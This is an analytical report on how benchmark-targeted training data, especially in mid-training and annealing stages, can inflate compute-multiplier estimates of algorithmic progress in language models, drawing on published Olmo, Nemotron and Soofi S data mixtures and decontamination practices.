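# Benchmark-targeted training data and the measurement of algorithmic progress in language models

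## Background on compute thresholds, algorithmic progress and the last stage of training

Algorithmic progress in language models is the fall over time in the compute (amount of calculation) needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Researchers often measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They choose a score, such as 60% correct, find the models that reach it, and compare the compute used to train each one. If a recent model reached the score with a tenth of the compute an older model needed, they count the difference as an improvement in methods.

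"Method" here covers the training data as well as the design of the model. Developers now add large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-like text to the training data, especially near the end of training. Such text may make a model better at most tasks, but it may also raise scores on the benchmarks it resembles by more than it improves anything else. In that case, the saving in compute measured on those benchmarks is larger than the saving on other tasks.

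### Training compute

A language model is a network with N adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training it reads D tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. The usual estimate of the training compute C, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is

C ≈ 6ND.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the factor of six. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. For networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters. The formula is rough but usable. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B,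 it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

The formula does not depend on what the tokens contain. Training on a token of advertising copy takes the same 6N operations as training on a token from a worked exam solution, so a developer can change the data, and with it the score, without changing C. C also normally excludes computation by other models. When a large model has written training text for a small one, analysts typically count only the small model's training, as Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Leaving out the large model's computation then makes the small model's training look more efficient.

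The compute to threshold is the value of C at which a model reaches a fixed score on a benchmark. It depends on the benchmark and on how the evaluator asks the questions.

### Four benchmarks and two ways of asking

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, that mostly test knowledge. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculations to solve. In a typical problem, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. ARC, from *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018), has 7,787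 school science questions, and its Challenge set contains only those that two simple word-matching programs got wrong. Each question in HellaSwag (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes the start of an everyday event, and the model must pick the most plausible of several continuations. People scored above 95% on it when the best models of the time scored below 48%.

Three of the four are multiple-choice, and such questions are commonly put to models in two formats. For example, *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluations (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), uses an ARC question about which material makes up most of the Earth's core, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the lettered format, the prompt includes all four options and the model has to produce "B". In the cloze format, the prompt includes only the question. The evaluation program appends each answer in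 turn and selects the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, usually after correcting for length.

The choice of format can change a score substantially. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models in both formats, without worked examples in the prompt. The models averaged 63.6% on MMLU with letters and 40.1% in cloze format. On HellaSwag they averaged 34.4% with letters, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 70.8% in cloze format. Part of the difference comes from how the questions are worded, since "which of the following" makes little sense without the list. But reading a lettered list and answering with a letter is also a skill that training data can teach, and a model that learns it will gain many points on MMLU without any more knowledge of history or chemistry.

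### How a better recipe shifts the curve

Suppose a developer trains models of several sizes with the same recipe (architecture, training settings and data) and plots their performance against compute on a logarithmic scale. The points form a rising curve. A better recipe shifts the curve to the left because it needs less compute to reach each level of performance. The size of the shift gives the compute multiplier, which is the old recipe's compute divided by the new recipe's compute at the same score. If the old recipe reaches 60% on a benchmark with 6 × 10^22 FLOP and the new one does so with 2 × 10^22, the multiplier is 3.

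Effective compute, which is the actual compute times the multiplier, expresses the same gain in FLOP. The new recipe run at the full 6 × 10^22 FLOP has an effective compute of 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is what the old recipe would have needed to perform as well.

This picture assumes that the two curves are parallel, but often they are not. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore define the multiplier as a function f(C), such that the new recipe with compute C/f(C) matches the old recipe with compute C. They compared how well the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and the older LSTM network predicted unseen text. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an undemanding level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. A multiplier is therefore hard to interpret without the level of compute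 or accuracy at which it was measured.

The choice of test affects a recipe's measured multiplier as much as the scale does, and more when the recipe includes targeted data. Targeted data is training data that a developer chooses, writes or weights because it resembles the content or format of benchmarks, or because it raises benchmark scores. A recipe with such data has an on-target multiplier, measured on the benchmarks for which the developer chose the data, and an off-target multiplier, measured on tasks that played no part in the choice. If the two are equal, the data has improved general capability, meaning performance across many tasks, including those that nobody chose the data to improve. If the on-target multiplier is much larger, a targeted benchmark is a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

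### Two ways to estimate annual progress

Outside researchers can seldom rerun a developer's recipe at several sizes, so they estimate algorithmic progress from released models, in two main ways. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the simpler one. For each level of capability, it keeps only the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, plots their compute against their release dates, and fits a line whose slope gives the annual rate of progress.

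Few models qualify for each line, so the slopes are noisy. Epoch AI's essay gives the extreme example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around five times less training compute. Taken literally, that implies efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, a year. The method also selects by design for models that used little training compute, so one small model whose data happens to suit the test can set the record and change the slope.

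The alternative is a fitted statistical model, as in the work of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They begin with 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and put every model and every benchmark on a common scale, using

score = σ(α(c − d)),

where c is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty, α a slope peculiar to the benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They then relate capability to compute:

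c = k log C + b.

Here k is the return to more compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Llama, each a family of models that share a recipe but differ in compute. Given k, each model's b can be calculated from its capability and compute. If b rises by Δb a year among leading models, the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k) a year. With the central values, k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, that factor is about 6. Published estimates by either method are mostly several-fold a year, with very wide error bars.

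Anything that raises scores at fixed compute is counted in b, including better architectures, cleaner text and practice exam questions. Pooling 38 benchmarks dilutes the effect of data aimed at one of them, but does much less to dilute the effect of data aimed at a whole style of test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that no single number can fully describe a model. Even so, their single number accounts for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. The exceptions look like specialisation, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

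*Algorithmic progress in language models* presents an earlier fitted model that uses loss, the error a language model makes in predicting text, whereas Ho and colleagues use benchmark scores. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an analysis from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that better data might improve performance on practical tasks much more than it improves loss.

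Researchers disagree about how much of the measured progress comes from data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues from experience in the field that better data matters far more than most changes to architectures and optimisers. Epoch AI's essay leans towards this view but doubts that the numbers fully support it. Gundlach and colleagues judged the existing estimate for data selection, a factor of at most 3, too uncertain to include in their totals.

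### The stages of training

Training a current model takes several stages. General pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, largely from the web. Mid-training follows and still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a smaller and more specialised mixture. This mixture contains more mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, often longer documents, and some general text so that the model does not lose what it has already learned. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, chiefly through imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

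Annealing means lowering the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters, towards zero in the final part of a training stage. It is also called "cooldown" or "decay". Developers often train the model on selected data during this period. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for bringing in the best data at this point: after trillions of tokens of web text, more of the same adds little, and smaller steps let the model settle with less disruption from noise. A jump in scores late in training can therefore come partly from the new data and partly from the falling learning rate.

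In practice the names overlap. *ReMiT* (2026) treats "mid-training" and "annealing" as labels for the same phase, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds "continued pretraining" as another. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want to keep continued pretraining separate, because it adds specialist text without trying to preserve the original mixture. They also note that developers use "mid-training" in different ways. The learning rate doesn't always follow a single smooth decline, either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two mid-training stages, of 850 billion and 100 billion tokens, and in each the learning rate rose from zero to a modest peak before falling again.

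Mid-training takes little compute compared with the training that precedes it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts its typical size at 100 to 500 billion tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter model above, 100 billion extra tokens would take 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 7% of the compute originally used to train it. Developers also have reasons for mid-training that are unrelated to passing a threshold. The same guide says its purpose is to prepare models for reinforcement learning, and cites an experiment in which one reinforcement-learning recipe worked well on Qwen models, whose mid-training was rich in reasoning, but failed on Llama models, whose mid-training was not.

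### Contamination, training on the test task, and better data

Contamination is the presence of actual test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. Researchers generally agree that it makes test results unreliable. Developers try to remove it by searching their data for word sequences that also occur in benchmarks, but Tu and colleagues observe that this misses reworded questions. An overly strict filter also removes useful text.

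Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, coined the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge about the evaluation task during training, without using the test items themselves. GSM8K, for example, comes with about 7,500 problems meant for training. A developer who uses them, or who has a large model write a million more in the same style, is training on the test task and has broken no rule. So is a developer who tries several data mixtures and keeps whichever scores best on benchmarks, even if nobody wrote a practice question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider all this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it distorts comparisons between models that have had such practice and models that have not. They propose giving every model the same task-specific training before the test, so that earlier exposure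 matters less.

Some data improves performance on most tasks. Web text without duplicates and junk should help a model with nearly everything, and a higher benchmark score then reflects a real improvement. But the same text can be both targeted and broadly useful. A developer may select a mathematics collection because it raises GSM8K scores and find that it also helps with physics or with planning a budget. Whatever the developer's motive, only results on other tasks can show whether the data is broadly useful.

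*TinyGSM* (2023) is an early and unusually pure example of benchmark-targeted training data. A model with only 1.3 billion parameters scored 81.5% on GSM8K, a benchmark that was then hard for small models, after training on synthetic word problems with short computer programs as solutions. This greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given score on GSM8K, but the same problems probably did much less to reduce the compute needed to pass a history exam. Mid-training mixtures today are far broader, and their benefits may be broader too. When a small model passes a threshold with little compute, the benchmark score alone doesn't show how much of the saving would also appear on tasks the training data didn't target.

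## What developers report putting into the last stage of training

Some developers of open models list each data source in their last training stage and explain their choices. Most of the data is filtered web text, mathematics and code that is only loosely related to any benchmark. Some of it is exam questions generated by other models, and a small part is reworded questions from the benchmarks' training sets.

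### Size and contents of the stage

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 5.9 trillion tokens in general pretraining and then on 100 billion in mid-training, less than 2% of the total. For the 32-billion-parameter version, they ran mid-training twice from the same starting point and averaged the two resulting models.

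Other developers make the stage much longer. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1.26 trillion tokens for the last stage of Loopie, a model that applies each of its layers twice. They report a first stage of 3 trillion tokens in one place and about 2.28 trillion in another, so the last stage was 30% or 36% of pretraining. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) used 6.58 trillion of 26.68 trillion tokens, about 25%, for the last stage of their model Soofi S. The chipmaker NVIDIA reports the same share in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with a higher-quality mixture for the last 5 trillion of 20 trillion tokens. For the smaller model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it changed the mixture only for the last 6% of training.

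Each model's parameter count stays the same throughout training, so these shares of tokens are also roughly shares of compute. Several of the stages use well over the 100 to 500 billion tokens that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives as typical.

| | Olmo 3 7B | Loopie | Soofi S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the last stage | 0.1 trillion | 1.26 trillion | 6.58 trillion |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 1.7% | 30% or 36% | 25% |
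| Web pages and documents | 32.5% | 19.6% | 42.8% |
| Mathematics | 19.2% | 10.0% | 5.2% |
| Code | 20.0% | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| Questions with answers, instructions | 20.0% | 27.8% | 8.5% |
| Reasoning and specialised science | 8.3% | 21.9% | 11.8% |
| German text | none listed | none listed | 15.3% |

The categories are only roughly comparable across mixtures. For example, Loopie's instruction data includes mathematics and code problems, and another model had rephrased nearly all of its web text. Even so, ordinary web text makes up less than half of every mixture. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the share of web text, including rewritten pages, fell from about 49% in the first phase to 38% in the second.

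Learning rate schedules vary too. Gao and colleagues call their last stage annealing but held the learning rate constant, because they wanted the best data to have as much influence as possible. Droste and colleagues lowered the rate over 5 trillion tokens and then trained on another 1.58 trillion at the low rate. They also tried a final decay to zero, but discarded the result because it brought no clear improvement on benchmarks.

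### Scores before and after

Ettinger and colleagues tested their own models and several other open ones at successive stages of training. The table compares each model's scores at the end of general pretraining with its scores after the later stages. For Olmo 3, it leaves out a further stage of training on long documents. The mathematics and code columns are averages over several benchmarks.

| Model | Tokens added | Mathematics | Code | MMLU |
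|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.1 trillion | 23.5 to 59.8 | 19.8 to 31.9 | 62.3 to 66.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.2 trillion | 48.4 to 69.7 | 29.8 to 39.7 | 71.7 to 76.9 |
| Marin 32B | 1.1 trillion | 25.8 to 49.3 | 13.9 to 30.8 | 69.5 to 75.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 3 trillion | 19.2 to 29.3 | 9.9 to 19.0 | 58.3 to 65.0 |
| K2 V2 70B | 2.7 trillion | 46.1 to 72.8 | 35.4 to 38.3 | 75.2 to 75.6 |

Mathematics scores rose by 10 to 36 points and MMLU scores by less than 7. The smaller Olmo model gained the most in mathematics, from the fewest added tokens. But points on different tests are not equivalent, and a model that starts at 23% has more room to improve than one that starts at 62%. Part of each rise may also come from extra training or, in most cases, the falling learning rate. The table includes no comparison runs that continued training a model on its old mixture with the same schedule.

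### More mathematics, code and selected text

Increasing the share of mathematics, code and carefully filtered text is the practice least closely linked to benchmarks. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes changing the data mixture twice, after 60% and 90% of training, each time towards high-quality sources such as Wikipedia. Droste and colleagues explain the timing by the learning rate, because they expect the model to retain the most valuable text best if it sees that text while the rate is falling.

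*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of a short stage of this kind on the model Steerling-8B. Its developers continued training three versions for 10 billion tokens each on mathematics and general text. The mathematics data was the same in all three, while the general text was real web pages, questions and answers rewritten from those pages, or a mixture of the two. In all three, GSM8K rose from 14% to about 43% or 44% and MMLU from 29.8% to about 37%. HellaSwag rose by less than one point, and HumanEval, a coding benchmark, stayed at around 3% to 6%.

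The gains were therefore concentrated in a few skills. Plain web pages worked just as well as question-and-answer data, so the format did not cause the gains. The mathematics base probably accounts for most of the GSM8K gain. The MMLU gain is harder to interpret because the starting score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have learned facts, or it may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

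The developers then chose the real web pages because models trained on them scored highest on MMLU and GSM8K, by about a point or less over the nearest alternative. Choosing data this way is already a weak form of selection by benchmark.

### Mixtures tuned by benchmark results

Ettinger and colleagues selected their data sources systematically. To test a source, they mixed 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text and briefly trained a partly finished model on the mix while lowering the learning rate. In the standard version, they compared the scores with those from training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Sources that did well went into a full 100-billion-token trial, and the team ran five main rounds of these trials. For mathematics alone, they considered 25 sources in 80 short runs and kept five.

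Between the first round and the fifth, the average mathematics score rose from 47.4 to 57.1, while the score on science multiple-choice questions rose only from 64.3 to 65.3. The team then gave the resulting models instruction training and tested them again. The average on this second set of tests also rose, from 35.2 to 37.3, so at least part of the improvement remained after further training.

When Ettinger and colleagues removed question-and-answer and instruction data and used more mathematics, code and worked reasoning, the mathematics score rose from 57.3 to 60.8, but the score on multiple-choice questions outside science fell from 77.4 to 69.6. Shifting the mix towards questions and general text cut the mathematics score to 27.5 and barely improved the others. The team chose a compromise, but a developer who cares mainly about one group of benchmarks can gain several points on it,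 with no extra compute, by accepting losses on others.

The largest mathematics source in the mixture, at 10.7% of all tokens, came from the previous Olmo generation. Its developers wanted to improve mathematical ability in general but measured success on the GSM8K test set. In a short training run, it added 38.2 points on GSM8K and 10.4 on MATH, a benchmark of harder, competition-style problems. CraneMath, a collection of mathematical web pages rewritten by a Qwen3 model, added 27.4 points on GSM8K and 18.5 on MATH. The gains from the source tuned on GSM8K were much more uneven. Neither run had a web-only comparison, and the difference could also reflect the difficulty of the problems in each source.

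Benchmarks can also guide decisions that don't involve data. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA made many averages of models saved during training and picked one with a good balance of knowledge, mathematics and code.

### Text in the form of exam questions

Developers also turn ordinary text into questions. Ettinger and colleagues selected academic discussions from Reddit and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite them as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. Their stated aim was to prepare the model for the varied question structures in multiple-choice tests. Compared with web text alone, the questions raised the MMLU score from 55.6% to 58.8% in a short training run and lowered the GSM8K score from 22.4% to 21.2%.

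For reading comprehension, they had a model write new questions about Wikipedia passages under rules inspired by the instructions that benchmark makers had given to human question writers. Scores on questions that require a written answer rose by nearly 2 points, mostly because of gains on three reading-comprehension benchmarks.

The format of training data can affect benchmark scores even when the content stays the same. The Olmo team tried adding instruction data with the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The base model began producing the markers in its answers, which the scoring program could not read, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to zero. When the team replaced the markers with ordinary text, the model scored 46.0%, so the fall to zero did not reflect a loss of arithmetic ability. The team removed the markers and the chat layout from the final mixture.

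Several developers take exam-like text from the same supplier. The largest single source in Loopie's last stage, at 351 billion tokens, is an NVIDIA collection that contains mathematics, code and general questions in the style of MMLU. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports using the same collection to improve reasoning and instruction following, and Droste and colleagues included it in the first stage of Soofi S. If such a collection raises benchmark scores more than general capability, it does so for a whole group of models at about the same time, and comparing those models with one another would not reveal the effect.

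### Questions seeded from benchmarks

Training data is more closely tied to a benchmark when developers give a model examples from the benchmark, called seeds, and have it write similar ones. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 new problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH and added solutions both as computer programs and as conversations. This closely follows the approach of *TinyGSM* but uses a different benchmark. Training on the new problems mixed with an equal amount of web text raised the MATH score by 13.2 points and the GSM8K score by 13.9.

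The seeds came only from MATH, so the GSM8K gain suggests that training on this data also helped with other mathematics problems. CraneMath had no benchmark seeds but raised both scores by more, so in this case a closer link to a benchmark did not produce a larger gain on it, though CraneMath is also a larger collection.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes using seeds on a larger scale. NVIDIA took multiple-choice questions from the auxiliary training set that accompanies MMLU and had one model write similar questions. A second model then answered each question several times, and NVIDIA kept only the answers that agreed with the majority. The result was about 3.5 million questions with explanations. Adding 1 billion tokens of them to a 100-billion-token continuation raised the MMLU score only from 77.2% to 77.5%. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from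 53.3% to 56.7%, or one more problem solved. NVIDIA interprets the results as stronger mathematical and structured reasoning, but such small differences are weak evidence for that.

For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the company extended the method to the training sets of many public benchmarks, covering science, common sense, logic, code and other subjects. It left out the test sets. Its stated aim was to help abilities transfer between tasks by showing the model many question formats and kinds of reasoning. In a 100-billion-token experiment, this data had very uneven effects:

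| Benchmark | Without the data | With the data |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Code, average | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Common sense | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| Mathematics, average | 87.6 | 87.9 |

The small gains in several areas are some evidence of transfer. The 11-point gain on GPQA is harder to interpret. The model started not far above chance on this four-option test, so practice with the format may have helped, but the new data also contained a lot of science.

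Some of NVIDIA's other data has a narrower purpose. For law, it converted existing collections of contracts and judgments into classification questions. It also filled templates with random names and states to ask whether the parties to a lawsuit come from different states, which matters for the jurisdiction of American federal courts. Together with regulations and case summaries, these sets raised the average on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7. NVIDIA reports no scores outside law for that run, so the effect on other tasks is unknown.

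Seeds can also come from test sets. To improve Python programming, NVIDIA identified 91 programming concepts in HumanEval, which has test problems but no training problems. It then had a model write about 14 million new problems that combined those concepts. None of this requires copying test problems, but the training data is designed to cover the same concepts as the test.

### Reworded training sets

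Droste and colleagues went further and included reworded questions from the benchmarks' own training sets. Their collection, QA-base, was meant to cover 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. It has about 3.3 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the last-stage pool. They present this as established practice and cite the MATH-seeded problems in Olmo 3 and the benchmark-seeded data in Nemotron 3 as precedents.

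They also name Flan, an older instruction collection made by fitting benchmark examples into templates. Flan made up 5% of Olmo 3's mid-training mixture, a hundred times the share of QA-base in Soofi S. Ettinger and colleagues kept it because short trials showed it improved question answering. Training on either collection is a very direct form of training on the test task.

### What decontamination catches

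The Olmo team focused its decontamination on the later stages of training because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end. Its program takes short word sequences from each training document at regular intervals and checks whether they occur in a benchmark. When it finds a match, it checks the surrounding text and removes the document if enough of that also matches. The team searched for every part of each benchmark, including training sets, because it used some training questions in its own evaluations.

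Decontamination itself took several attempts. The first version of the program missed SQuAD and handled DROP incorrectly, two benchmarks that ask questions about passages of text. The final version found complete validation or test sets, and much of the overlap was in existing collections such as Flan. When the team compared full runs with and without decontamination, the model trained on the cleaned data scored substantially lower on some benchmarks, including DROP and SQuAD. Part of that decline may come from losing legitimate training data, since the program had removed more than 60,000 DROP training examples. The same model did better on GSM8K, even though that benchmark had leaked completely into the original data. This is probably because the leaked copies had a different format from the test, an explanation Marin's developers had proposed for a similar result.

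Word matching misses reworded questions, but comparing meanings can find some of them. NVIDIA added this comparison for a small set of programming problems in *Nemotron 3 Super*. It converted each problem and its solution into a list of numbers that represents the content, and discarded anything too similar to an item in four coding benchmarks. The cleaning steps it lists for the problems based on HumanEval concepts instead concern imports, format and valid Python syntax.

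An error in Soofi S shows how leaked test questions can go unnoticed. GPQA has no training set, but the site that distributes it labels its only set of questions "train". The program that built QA-base selected data by label, so it included reworded GPQA test questions in English and German. Droste and colleagues tracked benchmark scores throughout the last stage and saw nothing unusual. Scores on a difficult part of GPQA rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while HumanEval scores rose more, by 18.3 points. Outside users found the questions shortly after release by reading the published data.

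The team withdrew its GPQA scores, recalculated its averages and removed from the data three other benchmarks affected by the same error. It now checks each source against a list of approved training sets and screens the final mixture for overlapping word sequences. The list should prevent this particular mistake, while the screening alone could easily miss a German paraphrase.

Even perfect decontamination would leave most targeted data in place, since new problems modelled on MATH are not copies of MATH.

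### Missing comparisons and missing developers

Measuring the effect of targeted data requires two training runs that differ only in that data, tested on tasks that played no part in choosing it. These reports rarely include such a comparison. Ettinger and colleagues came close by training on two versions of their mixture with equal numbers of tokens, one with instruction data and worked reasoning and one without. The version with this data did better in all six groups of tests, from multiple-choice questions to code, and its overall average was 50.7 against 48.8. This is evidence of a broad benefit, although the six groups belong to the same set of benchmarks that guided the rest of the mixture.

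Soofi S has the same architecture as Nemotron 3 Nano, which allows another partial comparison. Soofi S scores 1.6 points higher on HumanEval and 2.7 points higher on MBPP, another common coding benchmark, but 7.1 points lower on LBPP, which was designed with contamination in mind. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of exam-like data, because both training mixtures contain it and they differ in many ways, including the amount of German.

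The evidence also comes from a small and unusually open group of developers. Droste and colleagues observe that most developers who release a model's weights say little about its training data beyond the total number of tokens. The leading closed laboratories disclose even less, and their models often set the records that researchers use to estimate algorithmic progress. These laboratories have not made public how much targeted data those models received or at what stage.

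## How a gain in benchmark score becomes an apparent saving in compute

Developers report the effect of training data in benchmark points, while researchers measure algorithmic progress by the compute it saves. Converting points to compute depends on how quickly scores rise with compute, so a gain of a few points can correspond to a small or very large saving.

### From points to a multiplier

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues relate scores to compute with a regression, which they fitted to 56 base models (models without post-training):

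A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is accuracy on the benchmark, C is training compute, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. The point of emergence, c_e, is the value of log C at which scores begin to rise above chance. Beyond it, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the average difference in accuracy between newer and older models at equal compute, and ε is random noise. The cut-off is roughly when developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining.

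On its own, θ includes every advantage of the newer models, whatever its cause. To isolate targeted data, suppose that two recipes differ only in that data, and that it adds d points at every level of compute. Let a be the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute, which is α when the logarithm has base 10. The compute that each recipe needs to reach a threshold T is given by

log C_old = c_e + (T − r)/a

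log C_new = c_e + (T − r − d)/a.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the apparent compute multiplier:

C_old / C_new = 10^(d/a).

The threshold cancels out, so the multiplier is the same wherever both recipes are on the straight, rising part of the curve.

In an invented example, scores rise by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, and targeted data adds 6 points. The compute multiplier is 10^(6/12), or about 3.2. If the original recipe needed 6 × 10^22 FLOP to reach a given score, the recipe with targeted data needs about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP to reach the same score, with no change to the architecture or training method.

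Suppose that all other improvements reduce the compute needed to reach the threshold by a factor of 3 a year, and that the targeted data comes into use over two years. Over those two years, the other improvements give a factor of 9, and the targeted data raises the total to about 28. An analyst who compares models from the beginning and end of the period will report about 5.3× a year (the square root of 28) instead of 3×.

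### The inflation ratio

The true rate in this example is 3× only if the targeted data does not improve performance on other tasks. In general, targeted data inflates the measured rate by a factor equal to the on-target multiplier divided by the off-target multiplier. Multipliers suit this comparison better than points because gaining 6 points on one benchmark may take as much extra compute as gaining 3 on another.

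If the data also halves the compute needed for other tasks, the off-target multiplier is 2 and the inflation ratio is 3.2/2, or about 1.6. The general saving over two years is then 9 × 2 = 18, or 4.2× a year. The measured rate is still 5.3× a year, but the general saving accounts for more of it.

At an inflation ratio of one, the targeted benchmark is a fair measure of the gain. An off-target multiplier below one means that the data has made the model worse at other tasks, so it needs more compute to do them as well as before. This can happen when the number of training tokens is fixed, because exam questions then replace other text. With an on-target multiplier of 3.2 and an off-target multiplier of 0.8, the inflation ratio is 4. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), choosing data to match benchmarks gave on-target multipliers of 1.8 to 2.8, while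 aiming at a single benchmark often lowered scores on others.

The ratio also depends on which other tasks the evaluator picks. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training compute would have matched the benefit of various techniques applied after initial training, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text was equivalent to about 5 times the compute on science and technology benchmarks and more than 67 times on mathematics. OpenAI's training of InstructGPT to follow instructions was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the compute on instruction following, but produced no gain on many other language benchmarks.

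Davidson and colleagues derived these figures from other researchers' published results and have limited confidence in each estimate. But measurement error is unlikely to explain a range from one to several thousand. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to improve a much wider range of tasks.

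### Rising exposure and constant exposure

Targeted data speeds up measured progress only while models' exposure to it is increasing. In the invented example, if developers hold exposure constant after the second year, the measured rate drops from 5.3× to 3× a year. Newer models still have a 3.2× advantage over models without the data, but it no longer grows. An analyst might mistake the drop for a slowdown in research, although the underlying rate has not changed.

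A one-time change also matters less over a longer period. The same 3.2× raises the measured rate from 3× to 3.8× a year if it is spread over five years, and to 3.4× if it is spread over ten. If exposure fell, perhaps because developers lost interest in a benchmark, the measured rate would be too low.

The bias would stay the same size only if targeted data added another 3 points every year. This cannot continue indefinitely on a single benchmark, because scores eventually approach their maximum. But researchers replace old benchmarks with harder ones, and developers may then prepare models for the new ones. One-time changes on successive benchmarks could therefore produce a lasting bias in a long-run estimate.

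Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence on whether scores at a given level of compute are still rising, in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They fitted a curve to the 98th percentile of scores among open models after post-training, then checked how many models from the next period exceeded it. From mid-2024 to March 2025, the curves hardly moved for four of six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. On the hardest MATH problems, newer models exceeded the older curve more often than expected.

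A stable curve suggests that bias on those four benchmarks grew little, if at all, but it cannot rule out bias that was already there. The change in mathematics could come from better methods, more targeted data or both. The periods were short, and some of the stability may come from developers releasing new versions of the same base models, with no change in pretraining compute.

### Flat curves

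The slope a is in the denominator of the exponent, so a small gain in score becomes a large compute multiplier when scores rise slowly with compute. The table applies the formula to invented slopes.

| Points gained per tenfold compute | Multiplier from 2 extra points | Multiplier from 6 extra points |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 100 |

In the bottom row, even a two-point difference caused by the wording of the prompt would look like a nearly fivefold saving.

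The annual rate of progress estimated by Ho and colleagues, exp(Δb/k), is just as sensitive to k, the slope of capability against compute. They estimated a slope of 0.20 from Llama 2, which implies progress of about 4× a year. The first Llama family gives a slope of 0.18 and a rate of 5×, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. A low k raises the estimate because each unit of improvement is then equivalent to more compute, and because less of the observed improvement is attributed to larger training runs, which increases Δb.

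Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate but found no strong reason to exclude it. They do not know why the slope is so low. Targeted data could flatten a family's curve if it helped the smaller models more than the larger ones, but there is no direct evidence that this happened with Llama 3.1.

### Thresholds just above chance

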